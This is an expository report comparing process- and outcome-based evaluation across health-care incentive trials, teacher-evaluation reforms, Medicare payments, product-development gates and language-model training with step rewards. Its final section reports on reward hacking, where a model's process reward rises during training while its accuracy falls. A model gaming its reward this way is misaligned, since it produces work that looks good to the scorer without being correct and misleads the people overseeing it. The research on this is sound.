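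In the control group, 36.5 percent of mothers had a haemorrhage by this measure. Pay for practice reduced the rate by 8.4 percentage points and pay for results by 7.4, with no significant difference between them. The other three outcomes did not improve significantly under either contract. Providers can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99 percent of providers in the control group already wore gloves during delivery, an important protection against sepsis.

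The finding for pay for results seems to depend on the analysis. 3ie, which helped fund the study, summarizes an earlier analysis in which pay for practice reduced haemorrhage by 28 percent and pay for results had no such effect. The evidence for a reduction is therefore stronger for pay for practice than for pay for results.

It is less clear how pay for practice worked, because none of the five practice scores it rewarded rose significantly. The scores average dozens of actions, only a few of which affect bleeding. Providers under both contracts were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock drugs that control bleeding, so they may have improved the few actions that mattered most. But the researchers had not planned to examine those actions separately, and mothers could not always tell which drugs they had received.

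Providers paid for results also gave mothers significantly less advice about caring for their newborns, a drop that did not occur under pay for practice. Before the contracts began, many providers had said that newborn deaths were the hardest outcome to improve, and they generally blamed what families did at home. They may have concentrated on haemorrhage because they thought they could change it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of diversion, which happened even though the contract included a bonus for newborn survival.

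### Why one contract cost four times as much

Providers paid for results received an average of 56,812 rupees, and those paid for practice received 13,850. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect the extra pay people need to accept a risky contract. But the researchers set the rates without negotiating with the providers. They used a fixed budget and earlier performance data, and did not know how hard each target would be.

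Under the contract for results, providers could also earn money through good luck. With about 21 mothers interviewed per provider and the control group's newborn death rate of 1.2 percent, roughly three in four providers would earn the 15,000 rupees without improving anything. A provider whose true haemorrhage rate stayed at 35 percent would often have a lower rate among so few mothers, and because a higher rate brought no penalty, this would add about 3,500 rupees on average. Together, luck on these two measures would earn a provider about 15,000 rupees on average, more than the average payment for practice.

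The researchers point out that a less generous contract for results could have produced similar improvements more cheaply, if providers had responded to smaller rewards. The experiment tested only one set of rates for each contract, so it does not show how much more expensive pay for results has to be.

### Which providers responded to pay for results

Raith's theory of specific knowledge implies that pay for results should work best for agents who know which methods suit their own circumstances. About 59 percent of the providers had advanced qualifications in obstetrics or a related field. Under pay for results, the reduction in haemorrhage was 9.4 percentage points larger for them than for less qualified providers. This difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and not even by that standard once the researchers accounted for the qualified providers' better facilities.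 In their 2021 abstract, Mohanan and colleagues write only that such providers "may have performed better" under these contracts.

Comparing the two contracts makes the result look rather different. The table sums the estimates from the 2019 version to give the change in the haemorrhage rate, relative to control providers with similar qualifications.

| Provider's qualifications | Paid for practice | Paid for results |
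|---|---|---|
| Basic | −5.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Advanced | −10.6 points | −10.1 points |

The better-qualified providers did about equally well under both contracts, so there is no sign here that judging skilled people on their process held them back. If anything, pay for results failed to help the less qualified providers, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure even of that.

Some evidence suggests that providers paid for results used their freedom. Under pay for results, better-qualified providers were 36 percentage points more likely than similar control providers to say that they had introduced new ways of delivering care. Under pay for practice, the difference was 14 points and not statistically significant. But the new methods did not lead to fewer haemorrhages than following the guidelines did, perhaps because the guidelines already included good treatments for haemorrhage.

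Personality seemed to matter as well as qualifications. J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India* reports that pay for results reduced haemorrhage by 13 percentage points among less conscientious providers and had no effect among more conscientious ones. The incentive also worked better among providers less prone to anxiety. The average effect of pay for results may therefore depend on whom an organization employs.

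### Gatekeepers and agents over longer periods

The two experiments suggest different conditions under which paying for results is worthwhile. In Karnataka, providers needed to know how to improve the outcome. In Punjab, officers generally knew how to look for lower prices, but a slow auditor could keep them from getting those prices. An organization that already requires approval should therefore check how its approvers behave before adding a bonus for results. Long waits, requests for documents that no rule mentions, and a rush of approvals just before a deadline would be warning signs.

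Bandiera and colleagues suggest auditing purchases after they are made. An auditor who can't block a purchase has less power to demand a bribe, and the government could motivate auditors by paying them a share of the total savings. The experiment did not test this alternative. It would replace approval before the purchase with a penalty afterward, which works only if auditors can still detect bad purchases at that point.

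Gatekeepers' motives matter less when a program applies a fixed rule automatically, as in model training. The program can also check the outcome before the process. But a badly written rule can still reject good work, just as a bad auditor does.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how people would adapt to such schemes over a career. In Punjab, the autonomy lasted about a year, and its effects did not grow during that time. In Karnataka, providers received their only performance payment at the end of the study, so they had no earlier payments from which to judge whether a new method was working. Pay for results might have looked better there if providers had received regular scores, as the outcome-accountable forecasters did.

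Longer contracts could also turn out worse, because people would have more time to discover how to raise a score without improving care. And they would change who takes the jobs. Officers who wanted to enrich themselves might seek posts with more autonomy, and auditors who had profited from delays might leave. Bandiera and colleagues studied people already in their posts, so their results do not include either effect.

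## Schools, hospitals and product development observed over time

Field experiments on evaluation usually end after a year or two. American school districts, Medicare and many manufacturers have judged people or projects on both process and results for much longer and on a larger scale. Their schemes were not assigned at random, so researchers have to find a fair comparison afterwards. They can often compare places that have a scheme with places that don't, but can rarely isolate the effect of the weight given to process.

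### Three measures of teaching in one score

Until about 2010, teacher evaluation in most American districts was a formality, and nearly all teachers received satisfactory ratings. Federal grants then encouraged states to combine classroom observation with students' test results. Observers assess process by watching a lesson and rating the teacher against a written rubric. The outcome measure is usually value-added, the amount by which students' test scores exceed what a statistical model predicts from their earlier scores and other characteristics.

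The Gates Foundation funded the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which studied these measures and a student survey for about 3,000 volunteer teachers. The MET report *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compares four ways of weighting the measures and the survey. The table gives the results for middle-school English. The harder tests required students to write and explain their answers. Stability is how consistent a teacher's score is from year to year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

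| Weight on test gains / observation / survey | Correlation with gains on state tests | Correlation with gains on harder tests | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% / 2% / 17% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| One third each | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The researchers chose the weights in the first row to predict gains on state tests as accurately as possible, which left almost no weight for observation. Equal weights lowered the correlation with those gains by about a quarter but made scores much steadier. The MET project favoured putting between 33 and 50 percent of the weight on test gains.

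Equal weights improved stability most in middle-school English. In middle-school mathematics, test gains had 91 percent of the weight in the best predictor, and equal weights raised stability only from 0.86 to 0.88. The improvements in elementary schools were also modest, from 0.52 to 0.57 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.50 in English.

Observation was also only part of the reason the English scores were steadier. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013), the project's technical paper on weights, reports that the reliability of middle-school English measures was 0.89 for the survey, 0.68 for observation and 0.46 for test gains. The survey was so reliable partly because it averaged the answers of about 80 students.

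### The best weights depend on the target

Mihaly and colleagues treat each measure as a stable part, which reflects the teacher, plus noise. They then ask which weighted sum comes closest to a chosen target, such as the stable part of a teacher's test gains. The best weights are proportional to

$$(A+E)^{-1}c$$

where $A$ describes how the stable parts of the measures vary together, $E$ does the same for the noise, and $c$ lists how strongly the target varies with each stable part.

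Suppose an evaluator of middle-school English teachers has only test gains and observations. Their reliabilities are 0.46 and 0.68, and the correlation between their stable parts is only 0.17. If the noise in the two measures is independent, the formula gives these weights:

| Target | Weight on test gains | Weight on observation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable part of test gains | 90% | 10% |
| Stable part of observed teaching | 4% | 96% |

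Both rows use the same data and reliabilities. An evaluator should rely almost entirely on the tests to learn about test gains and on the observer to learn about classroom practice. The full analysis, which includes the survey, has the same pattern.

Equal weights are a compromise between these targets. Mihaly and colleagues found that, across grades and subjects, an equally weighted composite achieved 76 to 88 percent of the best possible correlation with each of the three targets. No composite predicted gains on the harder tests well. Even the best weights reached correlations of only 0.31 to 0.45 with the stable part of those gains.

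Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, argue that these results undermine the idea of a single underlying quality of good teaching. Evaluations built around value-added correlated at only about 0.4 with evaluations built around observation, so the choice of target changes which teachers look effective. The reviewers conclude that statistics can't settle which aspects of teaching should count most, which is largely consistent with the technical paper. The MET project's preference for balanced weights is sensible for a district that values several aspects of teaching and cannot rank them, but the data do not show that a district should value them equally.

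The project also tested whether the scores reflected teachers' work or merely the students they taught. Principals drew up class lists, and researchers assigned the lists to teachers at random. On average, students' later gains matched the predictions from their teachers' earlier scores. However, Rothstein and Mathis point out that only a quarter of students in some districts stayed with their assigned teacher, and no district kept more than about two thirds with theirs. The resulting estimates supported the measures in mathematics but were too imprecise to settle the question in English. Teachers with unusual classes, for whom bias is most likely, were also less likely to take part.

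Weights chosen for prediction may also be poor incentives. Teachers in the study had nothing to gain from raising these scores, so the data cannot show how much they would inflate each measure, including the student survey, if their pay depended on it.

### State reforms with no average effect

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, introduced major reforms of teacher evaluation. States started in different years, so *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) compares changes in student achievement in states that had begun the reforms with changes in states that had not yet begun or never did.

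The average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates rule out gains of 0.017 standard deviations or more in test scores, and of 1.2 percentage points or more in high school graduation and college enrolment. By the MET project's rule of thumb, a quarter of a standard deviation is about a year of schooling, so 0.017 is roughly two and a half weeks of school.

This design can establish the average effect of adopting a reform if achievement in the different groups of states would have followed similar paths without the reform. In the earlier working paper, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) found no sign that trends differed before the reforms. The result also held when they controlled for other education policies and used a national test with no consequences for schools.

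They also counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as annual evaluations, student test scores and feedback to teachers. States that required more features generally did no better, though states with very few may have done slightly worse in English. This comparison is weaker evidence about the value of each feature than the average result is about the reforms, because states chose their own features and districts could put the same rule into practice in very different ways.

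The consequences for teachers were usually weak. Fewer than 1 percent received an unsatisfactory rating, and dismissals for poor performance were rare. Where states linked ratings to pay, the bonuses were often only a few hundred to a thousand dollars, and most teachers qualified. Principals, who did most of the observing, had little time for it, and many were poorly prepared to give useful feedback across grades and subjects. Surveys showed the reforms reduced teachers' job satisfaction and sense of security without raising their pay.

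Even a well-run reform might have had a small effect. Bleiberg and colleagues cite simulations in which dismissing 10 to 20 percent of teachers in their first years would raise achievement by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. The published estimates rule out an effect of 0.02 but not one of 0.01. The estimates are good evidence that the reforms achieved very little as states carried them out, but weaker evidence against combined evaluation with serious consequences.

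### Dismissal threats in Washington

Washington introduced its IMPACT teacher evaluation system in the 2009–10 school year. For most general-education teachers, 75 percent of the score came from classroom observations, usually three by an administrator and two by a visiting expert. For the minority whose students took the relevant tests, value-added made up 50 percent and observations 25 percent. Other parts of the score covered school-wide results and contributions to the school community.

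Teachers scored between 100 and 400, and could then lose points for lateness, absence or other breaches of professional rules. Following the rules earned no extra points. In 2011–12, 12 percent of teachers lost points for breaches, 19 on average. A deduction of that size could take a teacher from a safe score of 260 to 241, which put the job at risk.

The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175. Those who scored between 175 and 249 kept their jobs for a year but lost them if they did not reach 250 the next year. Teachers who scored at least 350 could receive a bonus of up to $25,000, and doing so two years in a row could raise their base pay by up to $27,000 a year.

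*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compared teachers on either side of these cutoffs, a method called regression discontinuity design. A teacher with 249 points is probably much like one with 250, but only the first faces dismissal. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Teachers who stayed scored 0.27 standard deviations higher the next year. At the upper cutoff, the prospect of a permanent raise was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation improvement.

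These estimates apply to teachers near the cutoffs, and they measure improvement by the same score that determined the rewards. Most teachers' scores consisted mainly of observations, so the results largely concern process ratings. They remained similar when Dee and Wyckoff excluded teachers with value-added scores. Teachers may have taught better or only learned to satisfy the rubric. Students' results are more direct evidence of better teaching, and *The Effects of Comprehensive Educator Evaluation and Pay Reform on Achievement* (Hanushek, Luo and colleagues, 2023) cites later research in which achievement rose after low-rated Washington teachers left.

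The US education department's What Works Clearinghouse (WWC, 2014) decided that the first version of the study, a working paper, did not meet its standards because the paper lacked information on attrition and on whether the groups were similar beforehand. Dee and Wyckoff do describe checks for differences in teachers' traits and for bunching at the cutoffs, and they published the study in a journal after that review (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015). The design is still more convincing than a simple comparison of threatened and secure teachers, who differ in many other ways.

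### Ratings and salaries in Dallas

In 2015, Dallas began basing teachers' salaries mainly on a score that combined student achievement, supervisors' observations and, for most grades, student surveys (Hanushek and Rivkin, 2026, *Incentives Matter in Schools*). Supervisors made ten short observations and one long one of each teacher every year. Average salaries under this system ranged from $45,000 in the lowest category to $90,000 in the highest.

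The district also tried to keep supervisors honest. It fixed the share of teachers in each pay category in advance, so generous ratings could not raise the total salary bill. Principals lost credit in their own evaluations if the ratings they gave diverged from students' achievement growth, so Dallas in effect used outcomes to check the people who scored the process. The check worked only partly, as Hanushek, Luo and colleagues (2023) cite evidence of substantial rating inflation, although the relationship between subjective and objective measures changed little.

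No other Texas district is a natural match for Dallas, so the researchers compared each Dallas school with a weighted average of other high-poverty Texas schools. They chose the weights so that each school and its comparison had similar scores from 2004 to 2012. The Dallas schools and their comparisons still matched in mathematics in 2013 and 2014, which the researchers had not used to set the weights.

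By 2019, mathematics scores in Dallas were about 0.1 standard deviations higher than in the comparison group. When the researchers drew comparison schools only from the ten largest high-poverty districts, the estimate rose to 0.18. In the published version of the study, Hanushek, Luo and colleagues (2026) find no clear improvement in reading and attribute most of the mathematics gain to changes in who was teaching.

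A low rating did not trigger dismissal in Dallas. According to Education Next's *The Power of Performance Pay*, it could reduce a teacher's pay only after three consecutive years at a lower level. Dallas therefore relied mainly on pay where Washington relied on the threat of dismissal.

A second Dallas program gives stronger evidence about pay because the district introduced it and then withdrew it. From 2016, teachers at four of the lowest-scoring elementary schools could earn an extra $6,000 to $10,000 a year, depending on their own ratings. During the program, scores rose by around 0.5 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in reading compared with similar schools. The district removed most of the stipends in 2019, and almost half of the higher-rated teachers left. Scores then fell by 0.23 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in reading, according to Education Next. The analysis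 covers only three schools. Extra teaching time also started and ended with the stipends, so it may explain some of the change, although salaries made up 85 percent of the program's cost.

### What separated the successes from the average

All these systems combined process with outcomes, so the combination alone can't explain why some did better.

| | Most states | Washington | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
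| Dismissal | Rare | Immediate for the lowest rating, after a second year for the next | Not triggered by a low rating |
| Pay | Small bonuses, where offered | Bonuses of up to $25,000, then large permanent raises | Salary set mainly by the rating |
| Main estimate | No average gain in test scores | Threatened teachers' ratings up by 0.27 standard deviations | Mathematics scores up by about 0.1 standard deviations |

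The obvious difference is how much depended on the score, but large rewards aren't always enough. Dee and Wyckoff describe a three-year randomized experiment in Nashville that offered teachers up to $15,000 for their students' test results alone, with no effect on achievement. Broader measures may have helped in Washington and Dallas by giving teachers something they could control directly. But those programs were also permanent, unlike the experiment, and they changed which teachers stayed. No study has held the rewards constant and varied the weights given to different measures.

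Bleiberg and colleagues found gains of 0.09 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in English in six states and districts that a policy group had named as exemplary. The group chose them after the fact, partly because their results had improved, so these gains do not show that the same reforms would work elsewhere. A district can copy a scoring formula much more easily than a supply of teachers, and Bleiberg told The Hechinger Report that the reforms worked well only where districts had many other teachers to hire.

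### Medicare's shrinking weight on process

School districts rarely changed their weights in a way that researchers could follow, but Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, published new weights almost every year. Under its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing program, Medicare withholds part of its payments to about 3,000 hospitals and redistributes the money according to their scores. The share withheld rose from 1 percent of the relevant payments in fiscal year 2013, which began in October 2012, to 2 percent in fiscal year 2017.

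The process measures recorded whether patients received recommended care, such as a suitable antibiotic for pneumonia. Their official weight fell quickly.

| Fiscal year | Clinical process | Patient experience | Outcomes and safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70% | 30% | – | – |
| 2014 | 45% | 30% | 25% | – |
| 2015 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 2016 | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 2017 | 5% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
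| 2018 | – | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The change was slightly smaller than the last row shows. Medicare moved one process measure, on deliveries scheduled too early without a medical reason, into the safety category for a few years. It added another, on sepsis treatment, in fiscal 2026.

Medicare wanted payment to depend more on results for patients, and many process measures no longer distinguished between hospitals. Officials call a measure "topped out" when hospital scores at the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable and scores vary little among hospitals overall.

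The scoring formula made such measures awkward to keep because it magnified small differences between hospitals. A hospital earned achievement points according to its position between a threshold (the median hospital's earlier performance) and a benchmark (the average of the top tenth). If the threshold were 98 percent and the benchmark 100 percent, a hospital that gave the right treatment to 99 percent of patients would earn 5 points out of 10, and one that treated every patient correctly would earn 10. GRPO similarly magnifies small differences in process scores when it divides them by the scores' standard deviation.

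Outcome measures avoid this ceiling but depend more on luck. If a hospital treats 100 heart attack patients a year and their average risk of death is 14 percent, chance alone will put its death rate outside 10.5 to 17.5 percent in about one year out of three. Medicare later pooled deaths over three years, which reduced the noise but made hospitals wait longer to see whether a change had worked.

The program had little measurable effect in its early years. Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues (2016), in *Association between the Value-Based Purchasing pay for performance program and patient mortality in US hospitals*, compared participating hospitals with exempt ones, many of them small and rural, and found no significant difference in trends in deaths within 30 days of admission. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*,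 also found no greater improvement in clinical process or patient experience at participating hospitals. The death rate from pneumonia fell by about 0.4 percentage points more at those hospitals, but the rates for heart attacks and heart failure did not fall significantly more. The pneumonia finding is only weak evidence of a benefit because it was the one favourable result among several.

Small rural hospitals are an imperfect comparison for large urban ones. However, both studies looked at changes over time, which removes fixed differences between the two groups. The payments were also small, and hospitals had already been publishing their process scores for years. The program might have done more with larger rewards or from a lower starting point.

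These studies also cannot show whether Medicare was right to reduce the weight on process. Medicare changed the weights for every participating hospital at once, so no group kept the old ones. It also added efficiency and safety measures and increased the payments at stake during the same period, and any change in quality could have come from those.

### Gates between stages of product development

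A weighted score lets strong results make up for weak procedure. Many manufacturers are stricter with new products and require a project to pass a review before it receives more money. Robert Cooper gave the standard description in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). A project moves from a quick assessment to a detailed business case, then through development, testing and launch. Before each stage, senior managers hold a review, called a gate, and decide whether to continue the project, stop it, pause it or send the work back.

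At each of Cooper's gates, a project must first pass every "must meet" requirement, such as fit with the company's strategy, or it cannot continue. Managers then score the projects that pass on a list of "should meet" criteria, where a strength can offset a weakness. The design therefore places a blend inside a procedure-first gate. After launch, a final review compares the product's actual sales and profits with the forecasts that justified it.

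The case for gates is that they let a company pay for information before it commits most of the money. Suppose a product costs $10 million to develop and has a one in five chance of earning $40 million. Funding every such product in full loses an average of $2 million per project. Now suppose managers spend the first $1 million on a prototype and then decide whether to spend the other $9 million. The table compares a strict gate with a looser one.

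| Gate | Future successes approved | Future failures approved | Average profit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | −$2.0 million |
| Strict, familiar product | All | One quarter | $3.4 million |
| Strict, novel product | Half | One quarter | $0.3 million |
| Looser, novel product | All | Half | $1.6 million |

The strict gate is best when good projects meet its criteria. Novel products often have no established market to measure and no similar product to compare with, so strict criteria may reject many that would have succeeded. When that happens, the company earns more with a looser gate, even though it lets through twice as many failures.

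Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, found a related problem in projects that pass review. They surveyed companies about their development projects and found that projects with rigorous gate criteria tended to be less flexible. Inflexible projects were more likely to fail to learn from new information, which was associated with worse market performance for novel products. A team may be reluctant to change an approved design because reviewers will judge the project against the approved plan at the next gate.

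This is a plausible mechanism, but a survey can't establish that strict gates caused the poor results. Managers may apply stricter criteria to projects they already distrust, and people who know that a product failed may remember its reviews as more rigid. A study of market performance also leaves out products that never reached the market, so it misses both the money that gates save by stopping bad projects and the profits they lose by stopping good ones. The randomized evidence from Punjab on approval gates avoids the first two problems, but it concerns routine purchases whose quality was easy to judge.

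Cooper revised his design in the 1990s. His later versions let stages overlap and let managers approve a project conditionally when some information is still missing. The team can continue while it looks for that information, and managers can still stop the project if the findings are unfavorable.

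## Training with step rewards added to outcome rewards

Developers of language models can change the weight on process while keeping everything else the same, which school districts and Medicare never did. They can train several copies of one model on the same problems with the same algorithm and vary only the reward. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

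### Selecting answers and training models

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on math word problems. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters. They counted wrong answers and had people look for wrong steps in the solutions that reached the right answer.

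A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5 percent of problems wrong, close to the 22.3 percent for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But 19.8 percent of its solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent for the imitation-trained model. The wrong-step figures are rough because each comes from only 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed.

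Uesato and colleagues then trained a process reward model on human labels for the steps of 1,560 solutions. They used it to help choose one of the 96 solutions the language model wrote for each test problem. They also used it to pick the best of 96 candidates for each successive step, and trained the language model to imitate the solutions built this way.

| Use of the process reward model | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
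|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote among 96 solutions) | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selection only | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Selection and training | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Selection cut wrong answers by 8.2 percentage points. Training cut them by another 1.2 and did not reduce wrong steps any further.

The best-known result in favour of process feedback also concerns selection. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of solutions to harder, competition-style problems. Their system solved 78 percent of a sample of test problems by using a process reward model to choose among many candidate solutions. They did not use the reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

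Later researchers found cheaper ways to label steps and began to use the scores as rewards, with less favourable results. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear and reward hacking can be severe. A likely reason is that selection only chooses among solutions the model would have written anyway, while training changes what the model writes and moves it toward solutions the scorer overrates.

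Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found that with some existing process reward models, the reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell. They propose a scorer that estimates $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ contains an error if all earlier steps are correct, and gives the step a reward of $\log(1-h_t)$. If the chances for three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69. They sum to the logarithm of 0.36, the estimated chance that the whole solution is correct, so the total reward is an estimate of the outcome, spread over the steps. No step can earn a positive reward, so adding unnecessary steps never raises the total. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained with a program that had the correct answers.

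### Milestones from correct solutions

Yan and colleagues compute step rewards by matching text, without a learned scorer. Their experiment is the most useful for comparing ways of combining step and outcome rewards, because they tried three on the same models.

They first collected correct solutions to each problem from five strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dropped any problem with fewer than three. GPT-5.2 then listed the intermediate results that the solutions shared and wrote each in several equivalent forms. The researchers removed results that only restated the problem and favoured those containing numbers or formulas. During training, a program puts the notation in a standard form and checks which of these milestones appear anywhere in a response.

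Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The milestones might be that 33 numbers are divisible by 3, 20 by 5 and 6 by both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A response that doesn't subtract the 6 will give 53, but it still contains the first two of the three milestones.

Let $a$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the fraction of milestones in the response. The blend and the larger-of-the-two rule are

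$$r_{\text{blend}}=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)c,\qquad r_{\text{larger}}=\max(a,c)$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ unless stated otherwise. In the sequence, the reward is $c$ during the first pass through the problems and $a$ after that.

| Response | Blend | Larger of the two | Sequence, first pass | Sequence, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, using the three counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct, by listing all 47 numbers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
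| Wrong, forgets to subtract | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the second row, the process score does not credit a valid method. The blend halves the method's reward, while the larger-of-the-two rule leaves it unchanged.

The milestones are only a moderately good guide to correctness. For DeepSeek-V4-pro, which did not help make the list, a correct solution contains more of them than a wrong one about 63 percent of the time. How many milestones a solution contains also depends on how the model writes. GPT-5.2 answers 95 percent of the test problems correctly and MiniMax-M2 answers 93 percent, but their solutions contain 86 and 68 percent of the milestones, respectively. GPT-5.2 may have an advantage because it wrote the list.

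Unlike the outcome reward, the milestones also give the model in training some information from stronger models. So a gain over the outcome reward alone could come from that information as much as from combining two kinds of evaluation. The forecasting tournament had a similar problem, because its hybrid group received more feedback than the others. Comparing the three combinations with each other is fairer, because they all use the same milestones.

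### Accuracy under the three combinations

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B) on 3,870 problems, with eight responses per problem. They used both GRPO and DAPO, a later refinement of GRPO whose changes include a penalty for responses close to the length limit. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, which has 500 harder problems.

| Test, model and algorithm | Outcome alone | Blend | Larger of the two | Sequence |
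|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B, GRPO | 54.4% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.4% |
| MATH-500, 4B, DAPO | 58.4% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 66.6% |
| MATH-500, 8B, GRPO | 76.0% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| MATH-500, 8B, DAPO | 70.6% | 70.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |
| GSM8K, 4B, GRPO | 92.1% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| GSM8K, 4B, DAPO | 92.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| GSM8K, 8B, GRPO | 79.1% | 84.0% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K, 8B, DAPO | 87.1% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

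The sequence has the highest accuracy in seven of the eight rows. The blend usually helps a little, but it lowers the 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 under GRPO by 2.8 points.

The large exception for the sequence is the 4B model under GRPO, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.1 to 83.0 percent. On the study's combined test set, which consists mostly of GSM8K problems, its accuracy fell from 83.0 to 78.2 percent while its milestone coverage rose slightly, from 75.5 to 76.5 percent. So the model still reached the intermediate results but more often failed to turn them into a correct final answer. This is a natural risk when the model doesn't have to give an answer during the first period of training. The same schedule caused no such drop under DAPO or in the 8B model.

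Yan and colleagues report one training run for each entry and no error bars, and some of the baselines look odd. With the outcome reward alone under GRPO, the 8B model scores 13 points lower on GSM8K than the 4B model. They suggest that training on hard problems weakened the 8B model on easy ones. The low score could also come from an unlucky run, in which case part of the 9.6-point gain from the sequence is a return to the model's normal performance.

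The results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, need even more caution. Each year's test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Yan and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under DAPO, the sequence raised the 8B model from 13 to 16 problems on the 2024 test and from 11 to 16 on the 2025 test. It raised the 4B model from 8 to 12 on the 2024 test but left it at 8 on the 2025 test.

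When trained with GRPO, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters did worse on easy problems with every combination. The blend raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.2 to 57.8 percent but lowered it on GSM8K from 81.3 to 71.4 percent. Yan and colleagues think attending to both the reasoning and the answer may be too hard for a model of this size.

### Harder problems and longer responses

Yan and colleagues report that the gains grow with difficulty. They divided MATH-500 into three levels for the 4B model under DAPO.

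| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, outcome alone | 76.7% | 62.8% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy, blend | 76.7% | 64.4% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy, sequence | 83.7% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Average tokens, outcome alone | 357 | 1,245 | 1,761 |
| Average tokens, blend | 2,219 | 3,337 | 5,755 |
| Average tokens, sequence | 502 | 1,682 | 2,659 |

The blend fits the researchers' description, with gains of 0, 1.6 and 4.5 percentage points, but the sequence doesn't, with gains of 7.0, 8.7 and 7.5 points. The sequence's gain looks larger on hard problems only because the researchers report it as a percentage of starting accuracy, which is lower on those problems.

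The blend also made responses much longer. On easy problems, they were six times as long as with the outcome reward alone and no more accurate. The incentive theory predicts something close to this when extra activity can raise the process score. A response that tries several approaches has more chances to include milestones, and under the blend each milestone adds to the reward even when the answer is already right. The larger-of-the-two rule adds no reward for milestones once the answer is correct, and the sequence stops rewarding them after the first pass. Both produced much shorter responses than the blend.

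Length did not always increase, however. The 8B model trained with DAPO used fewer tokens per milestone with the blended reward (1,049) than with the outcome reward alone (1,349).

### The weight in a blend

The forecasting tournament tested only an even split between process and outcome. Yan and colleagues trained the 4B model under DAPO with nine blends of step and outcome rewards, giving the outcome between 10 and 90 percent of the weight. Accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 58.6 to 65.8 percent with no clear trend. It was highest when the outcome had 60 percent of the weight, but outcome weights of 50 and 70 percent both gave an accuracy of 60.6 percent, so the peak is probably due to chance.

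If the weight makes little difference, the nine runs are roughly nine repeats of one experiment. They average 60.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. All nine scored between the single run with the outcome reward alone (58.4 percent) and the single run with the sequence (66.6 percent), though one beat the outcome-only run by just one problem. Together they are better evidence than any one row of the main results that blending gives a small gain and the sequence a larger one. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also repeated the outcome-only and sequence runs.

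On both AIME tests, blends with more weight on process tended to do better. The four blends that put less than half the weight on the outcome solved 12 or 13 of the 30 problems from 2024, and the other five solved 9 to 11.

With the process reward alone, the model included 79.8 percent of the milestones, the most of any run, but its accuracy on the combined test set was only 65.0 percent. Giving the outcome reward a tenth of the weight raised accuracy to 84.4 percent. This is better than the incentive theory would suggest, because at that weight a wrong answer with many milestones can receive a higher reward than a correct one with few. Perhaps responses to the same problem often contain similar milestones, so even a small outcome reward determines which of them scores higher.

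In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Their process score is the fraction of a response's steps that match calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long responses.

| Weight on process | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 63.7% | 61.1% | 57.4% | 49.3% | 53.8% |

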